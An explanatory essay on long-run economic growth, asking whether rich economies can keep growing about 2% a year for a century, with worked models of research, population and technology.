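# Can economic growth stay moderate for a century, without stagnation or radical transformation?

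## The question and the historical record

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services an economy produces. Economists usually measure it with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. GDP per person is a rough measure of average income. In the United States, which economists commonly use to represent the richest economies, GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870.

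The question is whether the richest economies can keep growing at roughly that pace for another hundred years. Growth could fade as populations shrink and new ideas get harder to find. It could also speed up far beyond anything on record if artificial intelligence (AI) takes over much of the work, including the research that produces new technology. The historical record supports different expectations depending on how far back one looks.

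### Compound growth and where it comes from

Growth compounds, because each year's increase builds on the last. An income of 100 that grows 2% a year reaches 102 after one year, 104.04 after two and 200 after 35. Anything that grows by a fixed percentage each year grows exponentially, and its doubling time stays the same however large it becomes.

In faster-than-exponential growth the percentage itself rises as the economy gets bigger. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, and the first doubling takes 100 years. The economy is then twice as large and grows twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 50 years, the third 25, the fourth 12.5. The sum 100 + 50 + 25 + … never exceeds 200, which means that output passes every finite level before year 200. The general case is

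growth rate = s × y^B

where y is the size of the economy, s is a constant and B sets how strongly growth responds to size. With B = 0 growth is exponential. With any B above zero, output becomes infinite at a finite date (the example has B = 1), and that is explosive growth in the strict sense. No real economy can follow such a path to its end, so the equation can only ever describe a stretch of history.

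Economists sort the sources of output into labour, capital (machines, buildings, software and other produced equipment) and technology. They measure technology indirectly, as total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a factory makes 3% more with the same staff and machines, its TFP has risen 3%. Doubling both workers and machines doubles output but leaves income per person unchanged. Giving each worker more machines raises income per person, but with diminishing effect. An office worker, for example, gets much less from a second laptop than from the first. Long-run growth in income per person therefore depends mainly on TFP.

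### Three outcomes for a century

As a working definition, moderate growth is an average rise in income per person of 1% to 4% a year over a century, with no decade averaging above 10%. Stagnation is an average below 1%. Radical transformation is a century average above 4%, or any single decade averaging above 10%. Small differences in the annual rate become enormous over a hundred years:

| Average growth a year | Income doubles about every | Income after 100 years | A starting income of $80,000 becomes |
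|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 2.7 times | $216,000 |
| 2% | 35 years | 7.2 times | $580,000 |
| 4% | 18 years | 50 times | $4 million |
| 10% | 7 years | nearly 14,000 times | $1.1 billion |

The boundaries are a choice, since nothing in economics changes at exactly 1% or 4%, and other authors draw the lines elsewhere. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reserves "explosive growth" for growth in world output of more than 30% a year and treats a rise to 4% as one version of the standard forecast. The 10% line has at least a rough basis in experience, because even China, in its fastest years of catching up with richer countries, never sustained more than that.

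The clause about single decades matters because a century's average can hide a short burst of growth. A country that grows slightly over 10% a year for one decade and 2% a year for the other ninety years ends the century about 15 times as rich, an average of only 2.8% a year. Calling that century moderate would miss the main thing that happened in it, which is that incomes rose 2.6-fold in a single decade. A catastrophe that cut incomes and kept them down would count as stagnation by this arithmetic, though few people who lived through it would call it that.

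"Moderate" describes only the annual pace of growth, which can add up to a large change over a century. Average income in the United States in the 1920s was about a seventh of what it is today, and antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet have all appeared since. Another hundred years of 2% growth would multiply average income by about seven again.

### A century and a half at 2%

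Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. On a chart where constant growth makes a straight line, American income per person stays close to one, with a dip for the Great Depression and a rebound around the Second World War. This steadiness is odd given how much technology changed. In the 1870s Thomas Edison was just starting to experiment with electric light. Factories and cities then electrified, and the combustion engine, the aeroplane, the semiconductor and the internet followed. Some of these inventions automated parts of research itself, through better instruments and tools. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), observes that apparently none of them changed the long-run rate. Growth stayed at about 2% even as computers improved so much that an ordinary desktop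 now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s.

The straight line has two possible explanations. Perhaps a large economy absorbs even a transformative technology without much change in its growth rate, in which case the sensible default is to expect the same with AI. Or perhaps growth would have faded long ago without a run of extraordinary inventions, and electricity, engines and computers only kept it at 2%. The line fits both explanations equally well, but the second implies that growth would slow over a century without an invention of that importance.

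There is some reason to take the second reading seriously. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, calls the 2% record "surprisingly stable", but finds that part of the growth since the 1950s came from increases that cannot continue indefinitely, including rising levels of schooling and a rising share of investment going into new ideas.

The starting date also matters, because the familiar period of steady growth begins roughly where an acceleration ends. According to figures in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), growth in income per person rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century. People who look only at the steady period tend to forecast more of the same. In the survey that Davidson judged the most recent and comprehensive he could find, experts' average forecast for growth in world output per person up to 2100 was 2.1%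 a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If treated as a normal distribution, this implies a probability of about 80% that growth will be between 1% and 4%. But the survey gave respondents growth figures only for 1900 to 2000, and no information about earlier centuries or anything that might cause a break in the trend. Respondents also rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10. Although their answers are a fair summary of twentieth-century growth, they are weak evidence about whether it will continue through the twenty-first.

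### Ten thousand years of acceleration

Over the longer record, economic growth has accelerated. Gross world product once grew at about 0.03% a year, doubling every 2,300 years. By around 1400 the rate was near 0.3%, and in the twentieth century it reached about 3%, doubling every 23 years or so. Davidson points out that the first tenfold rise in the growth rate took thousands of years and the second only a few hundred. Simply extending this pattern would give a third tenfold rise, to 30% a year, within a few decades.

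The two trends conflict partly because they measure different things. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so growth in world output came mostly from population growth. The early acceleration in output is therefore relevant to future incomes only through whatever caused it.

Kremer proposed a cause that remains the standard one. In his model, technology limits population, because better farming feeds more people and their numbers rise until living standards fall back to near subsistence. Population in turn drives technology, because each person has some small chance of inventing something. Inventions are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use them at once, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions and everyone benefits from all of them. More output therefore supports more people, whose ideas raise output again. The growth rate of population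 should then be proportional to population itself, the case B = 1.

Kremer tested this on 37 estimates of world population going back a million years. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual population growth, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, and 0.073% a year from then to 1600.

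He also found a natural experiment. Around the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people means more ideas, the largest regions should have pulled ahead, and they had done so by 1500. The Old World had the most advanced technology and 4.85 people per square kilometre, compared with 0.36 in the Americas and 0.026 in mainland Australia. The inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of the four surviving societies ranking in this order would be 1 in 24. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because it comes from only four or five places, which also differed in crops, animals and climate.

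### How falling birth rates broke the feedback

In Kremer's fuller model, faster technological progress eventually ends the acceleration in population growth. Population can only grow so fast, so once technology advances quickly enough, output grows faster than population and incomes rise permanently. Richer people then have fewer children because higher wages make parents' time more valuable and families invest more in each child's education.

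Davidson dates this turn in the developed countries to about 1880. From then on, extra output made people richer and better educated but no longer increased their number. Labour stopped being an accumulable input, meaning one that higher output can increase. Capital and technology still fed back on output, but without labour the feedback was too weak to keep raising the growth rate. This reconciles the two trends, since the acceleration ended and the steady 2% began at about the time that birth rates started to fall. It also explains why economists interested in AI care about ancient population figures, since machines that could replace workers would be a kind of labour that higher output can increase.

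The timing could be a coincidence, and growth might have levelled off regardless of birth rates because discoveries became much harder to make in the twentieth century. Davidson examined this possibility using several growth models. In those models, growth would have accelerated if population had kept responding to output, even with ideas getting harder to find as quickly as they did. Once population stopped responding, the acceleration would have ended even if ideas had stayed much easier to find. He took this as evidence that birth rates were the main cause, but allowed that uncertainty was reasonable. His argument depends on models and can't be tested directly.

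A famous forecast shows that a curve can fit past data well and still fail when the mechanism behind it stops operating. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a faster-than-exponential curve to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way. But the curve itself was serious work. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, compared it with the actual count and found that it held until the 1990s, three decades after publication. The curve then implied a population that doubled every five years by 2016 and every six months by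 the end of 2025. Actual population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half as people chose smaller families, which the equation did not account for.

### Fitting a curve to world output

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, tried the same thing with output instead of population. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (four million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. He added chance to the equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth, partly in the hope that randomness would make infinite output possible rather than certain.

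Roodman's best estimate of B is 0.55, which means that each doubling of the world economy takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. In his model, the median date for infinite output is 2047, and the chance of never reaching it is about 1 in 10^69. Davidson used the same model to estimate when growth would first exceed 30% a year. The median was 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

Most of the historical observations fall near the middle of the range that Roodman's model predicts, which is impressive for a model that covers twelve thousand years with so few parameters. Roodman also ran a harder test, which he describes in a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy. He fitted the model only to data before a given date, then checked where the next observation fell among thousands of simulated futures. The model failed this test in two periods. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913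 was above the 90th percentile each time, so the industrial revolution was a bigger break than the model predicted from earlier data. All four observations since 1990 fell low in the simulated range.

The second failure matters more for the coming century. With B at 0.55 and output reaching infinity in 2047, the equation without its random term implies that the world economy should have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. It had doubled since 2000, which is 3.7% a year. An overestimate is what one would expect if the link from output to population had broken. Davidson concludes that models of this kind deserve little trust unless AI that can replace human workers restores the link.

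Roodman takes the result as a sign that a system whose growth depends on its own size is unstable and could shoot up or collapse. He does not expect output to become infinite.

### One long acceleration or a few jumps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Hanson (1998) described the same history, from two million BC, as three successive modes of ordinary exponential growth in world output rather than one smooth acceleration. In the version he prefers, a hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years and a farming economy every 909 years, while industry is heading towards a doubling every 6.3 years. His average error was 1.7%, against 10% for the best simple curve that runs to infinity, but some of that better fit comes from his model having more adjustable parameters.

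Hanson concluded that the jump reading counts against steady growth, although on that reading the economy could also stay in its industrial mode. He thought the next jump might come within a century. If the next mode is as much faster than industry as industry was than farming, the world economy will double every week or two. The evidence for this forecast is thin, because he extrapolated from two or three earlier jumps, and his preferred model put the next one in 1976 or 1996.

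Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little in the ancient data to support any particular curve of long-run growth. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to derive from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Newer archaeological series mostly show no clear acceleration before modern times. Garfinkel concluded that growth certainly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but that a one-off transition explains the rise at least as well as a trend since the beginning of farming.

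The researcher Paul Christiano, replying beneath the post, accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use. But he argued that growth accelerated through much of the period since 1500, the only one with good data, and that three separate exponentials fit that period badly. Roodman, commenting on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in strict proportion to output (B = 1), while any B above zero is enough to produce an explosion. Roodman conceded that growth may well have sped up in episodes, and took seriously the possibility that all of those episodes are over.

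Garfinkel seems to have the stronger argument about the ancient data, which are not good enough to distinguish a smooth curve from a series of steps. But the dispute matters less for the next century than its length suggests, because both sides accept that growth rose several-fold between about 1500 and 1900, and nobody disputes that it has been steady in the richest countries since. On either reading, the growth rate has changed a lot before, and 150 years of steady growth is too short a period to show that it will not change again, though neither reading gives a usable date for the next change.

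### Stagnation, explosion or collapse

Another argument is based on how long 2% growth is physically possible, rather than on the historical curves. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Open Philanthropy's co-founder Karnofsky argued that growth cannot continue at the present rate forever and must eventually slow towards zero (stagnation), accelerate until it hits some limit (explosion), or stop because of a catastrophe (collapse).

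At 2% a year the economy doubles every 35 years, so in 8,200 years it would double about 234 times and grow by a factor of about 3 × 10^70. A high estimate for the mass of the Milky Way is 4.5 × 10^12 times that of the sun, or about 9 × 10^42 kilograms. Treating all of it as hydrogen, the lightest atom, gives at most 5.4 × 10^69 atoms. Nothing can travel faster than light, so 8,200 years is too short to fetch material from other galaxies. By then every atom within reach would have to support about six economies the size of today's.

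The natural objection is that value need not use up matter. A better song or medicine can be worth more than the old one and weigh the same. Karnofsky answered this in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* with a deliberately absurd case. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as the world's output for a year, that a year could consist entirely of such seconds, and that one person lives such a year for every atom in the galaxy. Growth of 2% a year overtakes even that in about 9,150 years. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year; the correct number brings the date forward to about 9,000 years, which helps his case.) He grants that this is not a mathematical proof. But it makes the objection look hard to sustain, because creativity would have to make each atom more valuable than anyone can picture, and then do it again every few decades.

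This argument is convincing over millennia, and limits on energy and heat would constrain growth sooner than the number of atoms would. It also holds despite the dispute over ancient data. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky says that if past growth came in separate jumps, his wider case would be somewhat weaker but not overturned, because the modern phase would still be very fast and very short compared with everything before it.

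Karnofsky's argument doesn't settle whether growth can stay moderate for a single century, though. A hundred years of growth at 2% multiplies the economy by 7.2 if population stays level, and uses up fewer than three of the 234 doublings. Income could grow at 2% until 2126, then slow over the next thousand years and level off for good. The argument would still be correct, because growth would eventually stop. An explosion, by contrast, could start and finish within a century. Karnofsky estimates that an economy doubling every year would reach the limits within about 250 years, and one doubling every month within 20.

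If 2% growth were equally likely to end in any of the 82 centuries that the galaxy's supply of atoms allows, the chance of its ending in the next one would be a little over 1%. This figure is not a forecast, since the centuries are not equally likely when birth rates are falling and machines are taking over research now. But it shows that the size of the galaxy has little to do with growth over the next hundred years.

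## How research turns into growth, and why steady growth is a special case

Income per person can keep rising at 2% a year for another century only if technology keeps improving, and most improvements come from people who set out to find them. Economists have built several models of how research becomes technology and how technology becomes income. The models differ mainly in how the productivity of research changes as knowledge accumulates, which determines whether growth fades, holds steady or speeds up.

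### Why ideas raise everyone's income

The non-rivalry of ideas, which Kremer used to explain ancient population growth, matters just as much for modern incomes. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, gives the example of a computer chip. A company can double its output by building a second identical factory and hiring the same number of workers for it, without redesigning the chip. If it also improves the design, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Income per person therefore depends on the number of machines per person but on the total stock of ideas.

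We are in no obvious danger of running out of possible ideas. The steps in a 20-step manufacturing process can be arranged in more than 10^18 different orders, and someone who had tried one every second since the universe began would have tried less than a fifth of them. Most of these orders are presumably useless, so growth depends on how much work it takes to find the good ones.

### The idea production function

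The idea production function is an equation for how much new technology a given research effort produces. Let A be the level of technology, L the research input (the effective amount of labour that goes into finding ideas) and dA/dt the amount by which technology rises in a year. The simplest version gives every researcher the same output, ν:

dA/dt = ν × L

This leaves out two things. The first is that researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work, so twice as many of them may find less than twice as much. Raising L to a power λ allows for this. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their yearly output by about 1.7, and if λ is 1, there is no duplication.

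Existing knowledge also affects new research, in two opposite ways. Earlier discoveries supply tools and concepts that make researchers more productive. But people also tend to find the easy ideas first, and Jones compares this to a fishing pond in which each catch leaves fewer fish for the next angler. A power of A captures the net effect:

dA/dt = ν × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

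growth rate of A = ν × L^λ / A^β

The parameter β measures how steeply ideas get harder to find. With β = 0, a 1% improvement takes the same effort however advanced technology already is. With β = 1 and no duplication, each doubling of technology doubles the research input needed to keep the growth rate where it was. With β = 3, each doubling of technology multiplies the required input by eight. (Many papers write φ for 1 − β, so their φ = 1 is β = 0 here.)

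The equation also gives the condition for steady growth. The growth rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction rise at the same pace. L^λ grows λ times as fast as L, and A^β grows β times as fast as A. Setting the two equal gives

growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth of research input

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If r is 0.5, research input has to grow 4% a year to keep technology growing 2% a year.

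As long as β is above zero, an economy that strays from this path returns to it. When technology grows too fast for the research behind it, A^β rises faster than L^λ and growth slows. How quickly the economy returns depends on β. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, considers technology that is growing 2% a year when research can sustain only 1%. Growth falls halfway to its sustainable rate in 14 years if β = 3, but in 203 years if β = 0.2.

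### From technology to income

Better technology raises income by more than its own growth rate, because part of the extra output goes into new machines and buildings. Suppose that workers receive 60% of output and the owners of capital 40%. In the standard model, 1% more capital then raises output by 0.4%. A 1% rise in TFP raises output by 1% at first. Once investment has brought capital up by the same 1%, output rises by another 0.4%, which pays for more capital and adds a further 0.16%, and so on. The total is 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …, or 1/0.6, which is about 1.67%. So

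growth of income per person = growth of technology / labour share

Some authors, including Jones in his accounting of American growth, measure technology in units that already include the extra capital, so their figures convert to income without further division.

### Solow, Romer and Jones

In Robert Solow's 1956 model, people save part of their output and invest it in capital. Each extra machine adds less output than the one before, so saving alone cannot keep incomes growing. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) shows that this holds only while machines need workers to run them. If a country with a capital share of 0.4 doubled the fraction of output it invests, income would end up about 59% higher, and growth would then return to its old rate. Lasting growth has to come from technology, which the model assumes improves at a constant rate.

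This makes the model useful for many purposes but a poor guide to the next century. Most of the long-range forecasts Davidson examined for Open Philanthropy used models of this type. When such a model produces steady growth to 2100, it is because the modeller assumed steady technological progress.

Paul Romer's 1990 model explains technological progress as the result of research done within the economy. In its simplest form it has β = 0 and λ = 1, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. A country that permanently doubles its research effort therefore permanently doubles its growth rate. Jones (1998) points out in *Growth* that population growth of 1% a year in this model makes the growth rate itself rise by 1% a year, so that 2% growth becomes 4% after 70 years and 8% after 140. Growth did not accelerate like this in the twentieth century, although population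 grew and research effort grew even faster.

Jones's own 1995 model keeps Romer's account of ideas but sets β above zero. Growth then depends on how fast research input grows, while the amount of research input affects only the level of income. Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model because research produces growth, but something outside the model, usually population, sets the long-run rate. William Nordhaus had derived the same dependence on population in 1969 and called it a "peculiar result". *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) adds capital accumulation to a model of this type and again finds that more intensive research raises long-run income but does not change the long-run growth rate.

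| Model | If research input doubles once | If research input stays level | If research input grows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solow | No effect, since technology grows for reasons outside the model | Growth continues at the assumed rate | Growth continues at the assumed rate |
| Romer 1990 (β = 0) | The growth rate doubles permanently | Growth is constant | The growth rate keeps rising |
| Jones 1995 (β above 0) | Growth rises for a while, and income ends up permanently higher | Growth fades towards zero | Growth is constant |

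The research input in these models is research done worldwide, at least for a country at the technological frontier. As Jones (2022) notes, nobody thinks that Luxembourg grows only through its own residents' inventions. A country with a shrinking population can still use ideas from everywhere else.

### A century of 2% growth, worked through

A value of 0.32 for returns to research is near the middle of the evidence on how quickly ideas get harder to find. With that value and research input growing 4% a year, technology grows 0.32 × 4 = 1.28% a year. If the labour share is 0.6, income per person then grows 1.28 / 0.6 ≈ 2.1% a year, which is about the historical US rate.

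After a hundred years of this, research input is 50 times its starting level, technology is about 3.5 times as advanced, and income is about eight times as high. If 1% of workers did research at the start and the workforce never grew, half of all workers would have to be researchers by the end.

A single increase in research input does much less. Doubling it once, and keeping it at twice the level it would otherwise have had, eventually raises technology by 25% and income by 45%, about as much as 19 years of 2% growth.

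Running the calculation backwards shows what each rate of income growth requires:

| Growth of income per person | Required growth of research input | Research input after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 6 times |
| 2% | 3.75% | 40 times |
| 4% | 7.5% | about 1,400 times |

Moderate growth, between 1% and 4% a year, thus corresponds to research input growing roughly 2% to 7.5% a year. That range is fairly wide, whereas holding growth at exactly 2% would require research input to grow at one particular rate.

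The results depend heavily on the returns to research. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, found that research input had grown 4.2% a year, close to the 4% in the example, while the stock of ideas had grown 1.61% a year. Dividing the growth of ideas by the growth of research input gives returns of 0.38. Their measure of ideas already includes the extra capital that better technology brings, so the comparable figure in the example is 0.32 / 0.6, or 0.53. At 0.38, sustaining 2% income growth through ideas alone would require research input to grow 5.3% a year, or about 170-fold over the century instead of 40-fold.

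### Where past American growth came from

The example gets all its growth from new ideas, which was not true of the United States in the past. Jones (2022) divided the 2% annual growth in American income per person since the 1950s into its sources:

| Source | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | People can't spend their whole lives in school |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 | The share cannot pass 100% |
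| Better allocation of talent and resources | 0.3 | The gains end once no barriers remain |
| A rising share of workers in research | 0.7 | The share cannot pass 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Lasts only while the population grows |

The ratio of capital to output hardly changed, so rising investment contributed nothing. The first four sources together accounted for 1.7 of the 2 percentage points of growth, and none of the four can add to growth indefinitely.

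Schooling is the clearest case. American adults averaged about 4 years of education in 1900 and 13 by the end of the century, or slightly under one extra year per decade. Each extra year raises a worker's output by perhaps 5% to 7%, which comes to about half a percentage point of growth a year. Graduation rates levelled off in the 1990s. The employment figure mostly reflects women taking paid jobs, which helped raise the share of the population in work from about 55% to 62%.

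The other numbers are less certain. The 0.3 points for better allocation come from an estimate of how much the economy gained between 1960 and 2010 as declining discrimination let more women and Black Americans enter occupations that suited them. A separate study found that manufacturing became worse at allocating resources over time, though much of the apparent decline may be measurement error. Jones says he pencilled in his own figure.

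He also had no independent way to separate the contribution of the rising research share from that of population growth. He knew that ideas had contributed about 1 point a year and that the labour force had grown about 1% a year. He assumed returns of one-third (in income terms, so comparable with the 0.53 above), which attributes a third of a point to population and the remaining two-thirds to the research share. If he had assumed returns of one-half, each would have contributed half a point. The official count of researchers doesn't help much, because it leaves out a lot of relevant work, such as starting a new kind of business.

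These uncertainties affect the split more than the conclusion. Even with returns of one-half, three-quarters of the growth came from sources that cannot rise indefinitely. On Jones's preferred figures, if those sources stopped rising while the workforce kept growing at 1% a year, income per person would eventually grow only about 0.3% a year, which meets the working definition of stagnation.

A limited source of growth can still last a long time. Jones estimates that the research share has been growing 2% a year. Another century at that pace would multiply it by about seven, which is possible if it starts from a few per cent. But schooling has already stopped contributing much to growth, and something else has to replace it for growth to stay at 2%.

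### The knife-edge problem

It is surprising that American growth stayed so steady if it came from several sources that rose and levelled off at different times. The models are of limited help in explaining this, because most of them produce constant growth only when some parameter has one exact value. Economists call this a knife-edge condition.

Romer's model shows the problem most simply. If research input is constant, technology grows at a constant rate only when β is exactly zero. If β is slightly above zero, each advance makes the next a little harder, and the growth rate declines towards zero. If β is slightly below zero, each advance makes the next a little easier, and technology becomes infinite at a finite date. But when β is close to zero, the effect can take a very long time to become noticeable. With β at −0.1 and technology initially growing 1.3% a year, technology becomes infinite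 only after about 770 years.

Jones (2004) discusses a general form of this objection, the linearity critique. Growth is exponential only if the yearly increase is exactly proportional to size, which is the case B = 0 in the equation for long-run growth. A model of exponential growth therefore needs an equation that is linear in this sense, and the modeller ought to explain why that equation should be linear.

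In 2007 the economist Jakub Growiec proved that a wide class of models cannot produce constant exponential growth without a condition of this kind. Growiec (2010) generalised the theorem and traced the problem to the assumption of exponential growth itself, so redesigning the research sector cannot remove it. Davidson points out that the proof establishes only that an exact condition must hold. Some such conditions may have a good explanation, in which case they are not suspicious.

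Jones (2022) argues that relying on better researchers instead of more of them only moves the exact condition into education. In Robert Lucas's 1988 model, people's skills can grow exponentially forever if they keep spending the same fraction of their time learning. But this requires a student whose parents have twice the skills of another student's parents to learn twice as much in every hour of school. There is essentially no evidence that this happens, and if it did, the rise in schooling over the twentieth century should have raised the growth rate.

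Jones's 1995 model also has a linear equation, for population. He defends it by arguing that living things reproduce in proportion to their numbers. Some bacteria double every 20 minutes, and with unlimited food a colony would match the mass of the earth in two days. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) remark that it is difficult to think of any input other than people that the economy does not produce and that could grow indefinitely.

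The defence works for the past, because population grew roughly exponentially for much of the twentieth century, which in the model explains steady income growth. It is a much weaker reason to expect steady growth in future, because population grows at a constant rate only if birth and death rates stay constant, and birth rates have been falling. Davidson accepts Jones's model as the best explanation of recent growth, and concludes from the fall in birth rates that growth will probably slow during this century if people continue to do the research.

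Progress can continue through a slowdown of this kind. Groth and two co-authors have studied the many possible paths between exponential growth and complete stagnation, including some where income rises by a similar amount each year, so the percentage growth rate falls.

### Can new products keep growth steady?

A second group of economists thinks growth can stay constant without a growing population. Their models, usually called second-wave endogenous growth models, started with Young's *Growth without Scale Effects* (1998) and similar work by several others that year. These economists accept that research has expanded enormously without raising the growth rate. They explain this by arguing that the extra researchers spread out over more products.

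Suppose that 10,000 researchers work on 1,000 products, ten to each. If the population doubles, and the numbers of researchers and products double with it, people have more variety, but each product still has ten researchers and improves at the same rate as before. A constant population still gets steady growth, because ten researchers per product are enough to keep every product improving.

Jones (1998) showed that the original versions of this argument require two exact conditions instead of one. Within each product, β must be zero, and the number of products must rise in exact proportion to population. If the number of products rises more slowly than population, research per product increases, and so does the growth rate. For example, if the number of products is proportional to population to the power 0.9, each doubling of population makes products improve about 7% faster. If the number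 of products rises faster than population, research per product shrinks, and growth eventually depends on population again.

*Robust endogenous growth* (Peretto 2018) is the most direct reply to the knife-edge problem. Its model produces constant growth for what Peretto calls a "thick set" of parameter values, and the economy returns to that growth rate from any starting point. The model has increasing returns to research, which would normally make growth accelerate. But better technology also makes business more profitable, which attracts new firms and divides the market and the research among more of them. Entry continues until research in each firm brings constant returns, a condition that other models would meet only by coincidence.

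Massari and Peretto (2026), in *Super-robust endogenous growth*, extended this to economies with increasing, constant or decreasing returns to knowledge. They also estimated which case applies from how quickly countries have returned to their normal growth rates after shocks since the industrial revolution. The estimates suggested increasing returns, the case in which growth would explode if new firms did not absorb the research. This evidence is useful but indirect, because the speed of recovery reveals the returns to knowledge only if the rest of the model is right.

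Second-wave models face a different difficulty, which is that research has become less productive even within individual products, such as particular crops and computer chips. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, accept this but argue that growth can stay constant because the economy keeps moving to new products. In their model, a product gets harder to improve until firms run out of ways to do so, and then a newcomer replaces it with a different product that has room for improvement. For example, film cameras became more sophisticated until there was little left to improve, and digital cameras then gave firms new things to improve, including sensors, image processing and software.

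They fitted the model to data on American workplaces and to income growth of 2% a year. If population growth fell from 1% a year to zero, long-run income growth would fall only to 1.78%. It would lose the 0.33 points that come from a growing variety of products but regain 0.11 points, because new products start out below average quality and fewer of them would pull the average down. In Jones's model, the same change in population growth makes income growth fade towards zero, so the choice between the two models matters a great deal for a century in which population may stop growing.

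The result depends on two assumptions, which Aghion and colleagues state openly. The first is that the quality of a new product is proportional to the average quality of existing products at the time. Without this, quality growth eventually stalls and the model behaves like Jones's. The second is that the cost of launching a product rises in step with wages, since growth would otherwise accelerate as population rises.

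There is some evidence for both. More recent generations of American factories have started out more productive than earlier ones, and the number of firms has roughly kept pace with population. These facts show that newcomers benefit from earlier progress, but not that they benefit in full proportion, as constant growth requires. If a 10% rise in average quality raised the starting quality of new products by only 9%, each generation would begin a little further behind, and growth would eventually fade. Constant growth therefore still depends on an exact condition, though a more plausible one than in the older models.

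### The problem of too many products

A problem for all these models is that if growth has stayed at 2% only because research spreads over ever more kinds of product, a country could grow much faster by making fewer kinds.

Davidson raised a version of this objection to Peretto's model. In the model, banning new firms would, implausibly, send output to infinity in finite time. The model also implies that the number of firms should grow faster than the population, but many industries have become more concentrated.

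In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell found that the problem extends to almost every model of this kind. These models all assume that large enough quantities of old products can make up for a lack of new ones, since otherwise it would be wasteful for a population of constant size to keep improving the same range. They also assume that products improve faster when each has more researchers. Together, these assumptions imply that a fixed number of researchers could produce unlimited output in almost no time by working on a rapidly shrinking range of products. Real economies could not move researchers between products that easily, but even partly concentrating them should bring huge gains, and any country or large company could have tried it. Trammell accepts that Peretto's approach avoids the knife-edge but thinks it makes this problem worse.

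*The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates that, under standard assumptions, permanently cutting product variety to early modern levels would be worth as much as multiplying income by about 100. It is hard to believe that such a large opportunity has gone unnoticed.

Modellers can avoid this problem by assuming that extra researchers on the same product soon become almost useless, as Young's model does. After Trammell and Jones pointed out the problem, Aghion and colleagues also capped how fast any product can improve. Some cap is plausible, since no team could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. But a cap far above present rates of improvement would still leave large gains from concentrating research on fewer products, so it has to be fairly close to present rates. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution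 to Scale Effects* calls such severe diminishing returns empirically questionable. It adds that assuming them comes close to assuming the conclusion, because extra researchers could then hardly speed up growth in any case.

The objection makes it unlikely that product variety is the main reason a vast expansion of research has failed to raise the growth rate, though it may still play a smaller role. Trammell guesses that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the fall in progress per researcher, and he is reluctant to dismiss a view that many growth theorists hold. Davidson puts a probability of about 75% on semi-endogenous models being the explanation of recent growth. If these models are right, another century of 2% growth requires research input to keep growing by several per cent a year, whether the researchers are people or machines.

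## How fast ideas are getting harder to find

The amount of research needed for another century of 2% growth depends mainly on how steeply ideas get harder to find (β). Economists can't observe β directly, so they infer it by comparing the amount of research in a field with how fast the field improves. The best-known attempt is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020).

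### Measuring research productivity

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a ratio:

research productivity = growth rate of technology / effective number of researchers

If a field improves 2% a year with 1,000 researchers and still improves 2% a year with 2,000, its research productivity (the growth rate divided by the number of researchers) has halved. In Romer's model this ratio is constant, so a steady fall is evidence against the model.

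The study mostly divides research spending by the average earnings of college graduates, instead of using official counts of researchers. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. If a laboratory pays double for someone twice as able, that person counts as two effective researchers.

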